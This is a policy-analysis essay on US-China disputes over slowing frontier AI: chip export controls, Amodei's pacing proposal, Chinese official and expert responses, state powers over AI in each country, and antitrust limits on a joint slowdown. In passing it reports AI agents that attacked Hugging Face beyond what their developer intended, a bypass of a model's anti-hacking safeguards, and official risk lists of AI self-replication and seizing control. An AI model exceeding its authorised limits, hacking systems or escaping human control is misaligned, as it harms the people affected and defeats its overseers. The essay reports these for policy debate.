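The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department requires a licence for chips above certain thresholds. The main threshold is a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 and needs a licence. The later H100 scores more than three times the threshold. Other rules cover the machines that make advanced chips, and some apply to goods that foreign companies produce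 with American technology.

In December 2025 Trump said he would loosen the controls by letting Nvidia sell the H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. But a shortage of chips was still hurting Chinese companies late in 2026. In November Tencent said its next AI model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly for about a year, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed the American controls for delaying Chinese model development. If Sun is right, the United States was already slowing Chinese AI without any agreement to do so.

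Chinese companies can get around the controls in three ways. They can buy smuggled chips, rent computing time in a third country, or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation reduces the number of chips they need because they don't have to repeat all the computing that went into the stronger model. Amodei's demands on smuggling, remote access and distillation would block these methods, so together with the ban on chip sales they form a single policy.

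Anthropic openly describes that policy as a way to keep China behind. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic policy paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic and its Chinese critics therefore agree that the controls keep China behind, but disagree about whether that is justified.

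The chip controls are central to the charge because they slow China whether or not it joins a pacing agreement, and nothing in Amodei's plan would lift them if China signed up. A Chinese official would see that the people asking China to slow down voluntarily also want to force it to.

### Whether slowing would hold China back

The argument is weakest where it draws its conclusion. Amodei's first two steps, outside evaluators and coordination among companies in democracies, would not restrict Chinese developers. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China catches up. Only the third step would limit China's pace, and only if the Chinese government agreed.

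So the controls, rather than the slowdown itself, hold China back. The controls are also much older than the proposal, and Anthropic was arguing for them in the Senate nine months before the essay. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported in July that the company was again urging tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. Amodei already supported the controls in public, so he did not need a slowdown as a pretext for them.

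But the slowdown and the export controls are linked, and that link gives the commentators a better argument than the one they made. Amodei caps the slowdown at the length of the American lead, which gives people who care about safety a new reason to support restrictions on China. So Beijing has good grounds for treating the two as one package. Amodei presented them that way again in November, when he called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

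### Whether the risks are a pretext

The claim about motive is harder to support. A company can profit from a warning that is true. The best evidence for Amodei's warning is the attack on Hugging Face, which does not rest on Anthropic's word because outside investigators and OpenAI documented it. Liu's point about incentives applies more strongly to the claim that AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, because the evidence for that comes mostly from the companies.

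Chinese authorities also treat the dangers of AI as real. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China's minister of state security published an essay the same weekend as Amodei's. It listed six principal risks from AI, including threats to the security of the political regime. The Global Times editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". The most defensible version of the Chinese position is probably that these risks are real but Amodei's remedy is self-serving.

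The commentators also pointed to timing. Qi quotes JPMorgan's analysis that Chinese open-weight models released over the summer, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the best American models. Ma thinks this made American companies nervous. It may have, but the Hugging Face attack also happened that summer, and either could have prompted the essay.

The companies' conduct would be better evidence. The Global Times noted in its 18 September investigation that OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, but this proves little because the release came before Altman endorsed the slowdown. The newspaper also cited a Wall Street Journal observation that Anthropic had not slowed its own work, which is a fairer criticism, although it came within a week of the essay. If the leading companies keep up their pace for a year while lobbying for tighter controls on China, Ma's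 prediction will look right.

### The American reply

Anthropic answers that a lead gives the leading country time to be cautious. A country with an 18-month lead could spend three extra months on safety work and still be 15 months ahead, while the same work would use up a three-month lead. In its policy paper, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls. It says this lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

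This is a good reply to the accusation of bad faith, because it explains why someone honestly worried about AI would ask for a slowdown and chip controls in the same essay. It is much less persuasive as an offer to China, whose companies would have to stay one or two years behind so that American companies could be careful. The same argument would also support a Chinese lead, since China could be careful too if it were ahead. Amodei's preference for an American lead therefore depends on his further claim that an authoritarian government would use powerful AI to dominate others. China's leaders cannot accept that claim as a basis for cooperation.

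The Chinese might find a temporary disadvantage easier to accept, but its expected end date keeps moving later. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter article that disputes seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper, points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's paper moves the decisive period to 2028. Amodei's September essay describes the next three to five years, which end between 2029 and 2031, as the most important geopolitically. Forecasts can change for honest reasons, but controls that Americans justify by a short critical period will look permanent to Beijing if that period keeps getting longer.

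### The opposite accusation

Trump and his supporters accuse the slowdown's advocates of helping China. Leavy (2026) made this argument in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British online magazine UnHerd two days after Trump's posts. The same slowdown cannot both give China the lead and keep it in second place, so at least one side must be wrong about any particular arrangement.

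Trump and the Chinese commentators are mostly describing different arrangements. If only American companies slow down, America's lead over China narrows, as Trump fears. If both countries slow down while the chip controls stay in place, the lead probably stays the same or widens, as the Chinese commentators fear. Amodei proposes to begin with the first arrangement and hopes to reach the second, so each side is objecting to the part of his plan that would hurt its own country.

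The two governments' reactions also count a little against both accusations. If an American slowdown would help China, Beijing could have welcomed it or kept quiet. Instead the foreign ministry complained and the state press attacked the essay. And if the slowdown were an American strategy to contain China, Trump would probably not dismiss the reasons for it as a hoax. Neither point is conclusive, because Chinese officials may have been objecting to the chip controls, and Trump could want to contain China by other means.

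Qi accounts for Trump's refusal by arguing that the companies that want to slow down and the officials who do not are both trying to contain China. This is partly right, since Amodei and Bessent agree that the United States should stay ahead. But if asking for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, the charge is a complaint about American policy in general and no longer gives China a reason to reject slowing down in particular.

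### A slowdown without chip controls

The charge would be easier to judge against a proposed slowdown without chip controls. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause came close, since it did not demand export controls on China. No Chinese company had then released a model at the level of GPT-4, so the pause would mainly have held back OpenAI and its American rivals and was not a way to keep China behind.

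A joint slowdown today would restrict Chinese companies too, because they are much closer to the frontier. If the two governments capped AI capabilities for some period, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up to the cap. If the governments instead required every developer to add three months of safety work to each new model, China would stay roughly as far behind as before. Even without mentioning chips, a Chinese critic could object that the second rule freezes the ranking. That is a milder grievance, because China would give up its chance to overtake the United States but get an American promise not to pull further ahead in return.

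Nobody has offered to lift the chip controls if Beijing agrees to slow down. Amodei wants to keep the controls, and the Trump administration does not want the slowdown. Chinese commentators can therefore present the controls as the obstacle without anyone finding out whether China would slow down if they were lifted. If Beijing still refused, its main reason would have to be something other than containment, most likely that it puts AI development first.

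## China's case for putting development first

Chinese scientists and officials also have reasons for rejecting a slowdown that do not depend on American intentions. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. On 2 December 2026, he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and opposed restricting AI "simply because of one concern or another".

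Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears in the United States, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. If Beijing would still have its reasons for pressing ahead whatever the United States conceded, the argument is probably right that China won't slow down.

### The Hong Kong forum

Tsinghua University, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore hosted the 2026 International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published essays saying their companies had slowed internal work in recent months. The South China Morning Post reported the panel's response on 3 December. This account draws on two summaries of that report, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) and *China's AI Experts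 Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

Gao wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy and to restrict only those that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with interests of their own. He called AI an engineering system that humans build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Gong still supported some regulation, and wanted to make incident reporting compulsory.

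Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and moderated the panel, was more cautious. He warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Neither Kanchwala nor Faisal reports that he asked for a slowdown.

The panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, which brings Gao closer to Amodei than the headlines suggested. In his second essay, Amodei asks for a speed limit on it, and Gao would restrict systems that change their own goals. They disagree more about everything else. According to Faisal, Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities. Gao rejects general waits like that.

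Gao advises the state but does not speak for it, and the state press paid little attention to his remark. Legal Daily's *2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026), reprinted from the People's Daily, covers the opening speeches but omits the panel's answer to the Americans. Xinhua's report does the same. It quotes Harry Shum, chairman of the host university's council, as saying that AI has moved from what it can do to what it should do.

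### Development and security together

China's official doctrine is to coordinate development and security. In a 2016 speech on internet policy, Xi said that security is the precondition for development, that development is the guarantee of security, and that the two should advance in step. On this view, a country that stops developing a technology becomes less safe, because it loses the money, skills and tools it would need to protect itself.

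Xi applied the doctrine to AI on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official translation). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and in the same passage he opposed applying the idea of national security too broadly to AI.

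The doctrine has no rule for cases where speed and stability conflict. Gao's word "paramount" supplies one, and it recalls Deng Xiaoping's 1992 maxim that development is the hard truth. But Xi's speech does not rank speed and stability, so foreign readers who take Gao's remark as Chinese policy overstate how settled the matter is.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has argued that China must speed up for the sake of safety. He told reporters in Shanghai in September that American laboratories have far more computing power and may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. Chinese companies, he said, "may need to speed up their pace" until they can perceive those risks too (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agrees that people in American laboratories may be seeing more dangerous things.

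Xu has a point, since researchers learn little about dangerous behaviour from models too weak to show it. Amodei makes much the same argument for why a pause made no sense in 2023. But Chinese developers can learn from American accidents without reproducing every one. OpenAI and outside investigators have published accounts of the Hugging Face attack, and the two countries could share more. And if Chinese models are only a few months behind, their developers will soon see what the Americans saw, and Xu's argument will no longer give them a reason to hurry. Xu also said that China needs to balance development against managing the risks.

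### Growth and the AI Plus initiative

China's leaders also want AI for economic reasons. The working-age population has been shrinking for more than a decade, so the country needs more output from each worker. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline for the AI Plus initiative, which aims to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The guideline set targets of more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The current five-year plan (2026–2030) includes a pledge to "enhance the level of digital and intelligent development" (quoted by Hong Kong's innovation bureau, ITIB, 2026).

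China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and the country had more than 6,200 AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That is less than 1% of China's yearly output of roughly 140 trillion yuan, so the growth Beijing hopes for has to come mainly from the factories, hospitals and offices that use AI, rather than from the companies that make it. *China's AI strategy hailed* (Yang, 2026) reports that one speaker at a forum in March singled out the government's efforts to get companies and public bodies to adopt AI.

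This is a strong argument against halting AI, but a weaker one against pacing the frontier. A factory will probably take years to make full use of today's models, and it can install them while newer ones wait for safety checks. Pacing still has a cost, because newer models are usually more reliable and can take on longer tasks. Suppose a new generation of models would raise China's output by 0.5%, or 700 billion yuan a year, once companies had adopted it. A three-month delay would then cost about 175 billion yuan, or $25 billion. A government might accept that loss to avoid a serious accident, but it would be harder to accept if the delays added up and each generation fell further behind schedule.

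The estimate depends on the assumed 0.5%, and nobody knows the true figure. If AI is about to transform the economy, a delay would cost far more. But models that could transform the economy would also be more dangerous, so checking them would be more valuable too.

### Every country's right to the technology

Chinese diplomats argue that every country is entitled to develop AI. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use it, whatever their size, strength or social system. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in July 2025, adds practical proposals on computing infrastructure, open-source cooperation and training for poorer countries. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that month. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, founded it by signing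 an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

In his speech the next day, Xi warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI", meaning a lasting divide between countries that have the technology and those that do not. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. After the September summit, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun returned to the theme, calling for "a fairer and more equitable global AI governance system" with the United Nations at its centre, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

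Developing countries could have a right to use AI even if frontier development slowed. Hardly any of them train frontier models, and slower progress in San Francisco or Hangzhou would not take away existing AI tools such as weather warnings. It would delay better and cheaper tools, and that delay would matter most where doctors and teachers are scarce. But developing countries would also suffer from a large AI-driven cyberattack, and many of them have less money for defence.

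The objection about who decides is harder to answer, because under Amodei's plan most of the world would live with limits it had not helped to set. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That is a reason to bring more countries into any decision about pace, including the decision to go as fast as possible, which Chinese and American companies are now making for everyone else.

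### Open-weight models and what a slowdown would cost

The openness that Chinese officials call for in AI is also a way for Chinese companies to compete. Xi asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and Moonshot AI's Kimi models are free to download. A company that gives away its model can still charge customers for running it, rent out computing power or sell services built on the model. Outside developers find faults and adapt the model to new uses at their own expense. Businesses abroad that build on it also come to depend on Chinese technology, even if they never pay a Chinese company.

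These models do not have to be the world's best. Wu (2026), in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, calls them "cheap-enough, good-enough" and thinks their mass adoption is reducing the profits on premium AI. American prices provide some evidence for this. OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% and 20% for two of its GPT-5.6 models over the summer, and Anthropic abandoned a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes these changes to Chinese competition, though the cost of running models has been falling for other reasons too.

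How a slowdown would affect this strategy depends on the rule. If only American companies slowed, free Chinese models would move closer to the leading paid models and become more attractive. A joint rule requiring safety checks before release would cause the strategy much more difficulty, because a company cannot take back an open-weight model. OpenAI can withdraw a closed model the same day it discovers that the model helps people build weapons, but Moonshot cannot delete Kimi from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a little further training. Careful evaluators would therefore want more evidence before approving an open-weight release than a closed one, and might never approve open-weight releases above some level of capability.

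Under joint pacing, Chinese companies could keep giving away weaker models, and most of the practical uses in AI Plus would continue. But the companies could no longer put pressure on American prices by offering near-frontier models for free. This is probably the largest commercial loss that joint pacing would impose on China in particular, and it would remain even if Washington lifted every chip control.

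Open weights also undermine one Chinese reason for worrying less about rogue AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China trust the state to regain control, and that Beijing would probably "pull the plug" and impose an internet blackout. That might contain a system running in a Chinese data centre, but it would not affect copies of a Chinese model in Brazil or Germany.

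### Rules for risky systems

Gao argues for targeted rules on the grounds that only certain AI systems are dangerous, regulators can tell which ones, and restricting them leaves everyone else free to make progress. For many harms, targeted rules are plainly better than slowing all frontier models. A government worried about fake videos can require labels on them, and one worried about faulty diagnoses can test medical software.

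Hacking is a harder case because the skill comes from general ability. A model that is better at reading code, planning and correcting its own mistakes is better at both repairing software and breaking into it, even if its developer never trained it to attack anything. Regulators cannot single out a hacking model before training, because it is the same model that companies want for programming. They can measure its hacking skill only after training, when its developer may already be running thousands of copies.

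The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July went beyond what OpenAI intended, so Gao's criterion would cover them, but OpenAI learned this only after the attack. Xue warned the panel about this problem. If companies cannot tell in advance which model will exceed its limits, regulators must treat every new frontier model as potentially risky until someone has checked it. Because the checks take time, the targeted rule becomes a form of pacing.

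Gong compares AI to aviation and proposes compulsory incident reports, but an AI industry run like aviation would also have long approvals and occasional halts. American regulators say that certifying a new type of airliner can take five to nine years, far longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants. Regulators also ground aircraft when they do not understand a failure. In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, China was the first country to ground the model.

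Gong could reply that aviation regulators don't limit how fast the industry advances. Approval takes as long as the evidence requires, and a manufacturer that proves its design safe may sell it. A fixed waiting period would delay safe AI models along with dangerous ones. Tests would be better than waiting periods if they were good enough, but AI developers still discover new kinds of failure by running their models, whereas engineers have had a century to learn how aircraft fail. Until the tests improve, a minimum period for checking is a crude but reasonable substitute.

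The market alone would tend to set too fast a pace, because a company that takes extra care loses customers to rivals that do not, while the damage from a serious accident would fall largely on other people. Altman said that slowing OpenAI's internal work had come "at a real competitive cost".

### Chinese calls for caution

Chinese leaders do not dismiss the danger of losing control of AI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026) reports that Xi said in Shanghai that AI must always be "under human control" and repeated the point in Washington in September. The phrase can cover several worries. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column about the security minister's September essay, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. A government can try to prevent that by controlling users and content,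 without slowing model development.

But official documents also describe AI as a threat. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee in September 2024, lists the risk that AI could acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its principles. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Beijing released another update in September 2026 while rejecting the pacing plan. These frameworks are non-binding guidance.

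In November, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflict with what people want and that might endanger humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks no equally authoritative Chinese outlet has used stronger language about existential risk, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article did not call for a slowdown and may not signal a change of policy, but it weakens the argument that Beijing refuses to slow down because it thinks the danger is imaginary.

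Some senior scientists have gone further and endorsed limits. Andrew Yao, who is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, both work at Tsinghua. In March 2024 they joined Western researchers in Beijing to sign a statement of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Two months later *Science* published an article that Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan wrote with others. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* argued that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear.

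This differs from Amodei's proposal because a halt would follow a warning sign rather than apply to every model. It is still much stricter than leaving the pace to the market. It also shows that scientists at the top of a Chinese university can hold such views, although their signatures are not evidence of how much they influence policy.

Chinese companies are approaching the red line on self-improvement. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If Zhipu succeeds, Chinese officials will have to decide whether its model is development they want to protect or one of the few systems that even Gao would restrict.

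## Who has the power to set the pace in each country

If Chinese officials decided to hold back a model that trains itself, they would need some means of doing it, and China has published no rule that limits how fast its companies may improve their models. The United States has no AI safety statute, but in June 2026 its government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable models in a single evening. Even so, foreign observers often assume that Beijing could simply order a company to hold back a model and that Washington could not.

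State control over AI means a government's ability to tell AI companies what they must or may not do. It covers four separate powers:

- **Content:** what models may say.
- **Release:** whether and when a company may offer a model to customers.
- **Inputs:** the chips, electricity and data that companies need for training.
- **Speed:** how large a model a company may train, how soon it may start the next one, and how much of that work it may hand over to AI.

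Pacing means using power to control how fast companies develop AI. A government can use its other powers to slow companies down, but it may have all of those powers and still let its companies race.

### What models may say

Since August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Under a supporting technical standard, each company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

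These rules take up Chinese companies' time and make their models less useful on some subjects, but they have little effect on how fast the models become more capable. A company could train a model ten times as capable as its last one and give it the same test.

The First Amendment leaves American officials much less power over content. Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" applies to models that federal agencies buy, not to those that companies sell to the public. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, warns that officials could now secretly demand changes to a model's answers before letting a company release it. The think tank finds this easy to imagine but cites no case. The free-market James Madison Institute has a similar fear and points to China, where a registration process grew into a licensing regime.

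### Registration in China

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first assess its safety and file the results with the regulator. Chinese law calls this a filing, but in practice it is a licence, because officials test the model themselves and the company cannot launch until they accept the filing. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services.

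Officials could use this approval process to slow AI without passing a law. They have done the same with video games, which also need approval. From July 2021 to April 2022, they approved no new games while tightening the rules on how long children could play. A similar freeze would stop Chinese companies from launching better chatbots at home.

A freeze under China's 2023 rules would not stop companies from building better models, because the rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could keep training models, use them in its own laboratory and start work on the next generation. The rules are also written for services, so it is less clear how they apply to a company that posts a model's weights for anyone abroad to download.

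China's amended Cybersecurity Law, one of the country's main technology statutes, took effect in January 2026 with a new article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research on algorithms and building up computing power and training data. It also calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and stronger safety supervision. The article gives officials a firmer basis for future rules but sets no limit on training.

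### The June withdrawal in the United States

The American government's formal power over release is much weaker. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to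 find the risks.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

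The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

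Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department often sends American companies such private letters about chip sales to China, but had never sent one this broad. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies several other novelties in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. The regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it may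 not have had that authority in June.

A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Such cases are hard to win, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

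The letter came closer to controlling Anthropic's speed than most accounts noticed, although it did not forbid the company to train anything. A laboratory will work more slowly if its foreign researchers may not use its best model to help build the next one. The effect was brief because Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restrictions on 26 June, but a government that wanted to slow a laboratory down could keep such restrictions in place.

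### Whether this amounts to licensing

On the day of that exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

Several analysts concluded that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for frontier models. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) described it that way in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. So did the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. Adam Conner made the fullest case in his article for the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together did. He thinks OpenAI could hardly treat a government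 request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

The argument is persuasive for the one summer and two companies it covers. OpenAI's motive is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the company said this process should not become the long-term default. The process may even fall short of licensing, since an applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. Two months later, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers. They also did not know whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments, which would matter for any international system of checks.

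Trump's claim that AI needs no guardrail beyond existing law and a strong president describes this arrangement fairly well. The June withdrawal gives the claim some support, since the executive acted within days without waiting for Congress. But a president will use this discretion only against dangers he believes in. Trump's officials acted over hacking, while he calls the idea of AI escaping human control a hoax. A president can also use that discretion against his opponents. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts when it sent the letter. Conner notes that under secret rules, officials could give one party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

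The delays also carried the risk that officials cite when they reject a slowdown. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis company RANE, warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, and the administration accepted that risk for several weeks.

### Chips, power and planning

China's government has more say than the American government over the hardware its companies use to train AI. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Five-year plans, subsidies and state-owned power companies also give Beijing influence over where companies build data centres and how large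 those centres are. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI and computing power.

He was worried about wasteful investment, and the chip instructions were meant to build up Chinese suppliers, so neither was about safety. But Nvidia's chips were generally better than the Chinese alternatives, so rejecting them probably slowed some Chinese training. Beijing has therefore already accepted slower AI for the sake of self-reliance, which it valued more. The same method would work for safety if China's leaders wanted to use it that way.

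The US federal government controls which chips can be exported but does little to ration them at home. Private companies buy most of the chips, and state and local officials make many of the decisions about the land, water and power that data centres need. A town that rejects a data centre may delay a company, but it has no influence over which model the company trains elsewhere.

### Whether supervision makes a slowdown unnecessary

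Neither country has a national rule that caps the size of a training run, the capability of a model or the share of research that AI may do. President Joe Biden's 2023 order came closest in the United States. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it didn't stop them from training it, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't limit what they train.

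A Chinese official could argue that Beijing doesn't need such a limit and can safely let companies move fast, because it can stop them quickly. Its regulators test models before public release and can order a company to stop whenever something looks wrong. In November 2020, they halted the stock market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

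The attack on Hugging Face, by agents running mainly on an unreleased model, shows the weakness in this argument. A Chinese company in OpenAI's position would not yet have had to register its model, and the regulator's thousands of questions would not have revealed what a large group of agents does when left to work on a hard task. China's laws against hacking would apply only after the attack. An order to stop is useful only if officials know in time to give it, and OpenAI itself did not know.

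This kind of supervision does give China one advantage, because the regulator already has testing offices and a list of companies, and is used to turning companies down. It could build a pacing rule on these if it extended its tests to dangerous capabilities and to models still in the laboratory. Until then, close control over what a chatbot says about politics is poor evidence that its developer has the next model under control.

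### Sacks and the antitrust problem

American companies could try to slow down together without a government order. On 13 September, David Sacks told them to do so if they wished, but to stop asking for favours in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused them of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected an approval process that would replace product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause. He was somewhat more open to regulation the next day, when he told Bloomberg that he supported standards for transparency and audits as long as the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to a summary by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

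Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But such an agreement would be legally risky, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each release a better model every three months because each fears losing customers to the other. If they agree to release one every six months, neither loses customers, and subscribers pay the same price for older models. To an antitrust lawyer, this would look much like an agreement to limit production.

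A company may slow down on its own, and its rivals may independently do the same. The antitrust offence is agreeing to slow down together, even if nothing is in writing. A good motive does not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the engineers could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. A 1969 case is even closer to an agreement to slow AI. American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls.

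On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against the AI companies in California. They allege that the laboratory heads made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed the essay (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and the law has long allowed competitors to lobby together.

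The case looks weak because the endorsements set no common limit. But the companies would strengthen the case against them if they now agreed on a common pace, as Amodei proposed. Plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect triple damages. Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. That is true of inviting in evaluators, which each company can do alone, but much less true of setting a shared limit. Even sharing security information can create some antitrust risk, as ProMarket argued about Project Glasswing, a coalition of technology companies working on software flaws.

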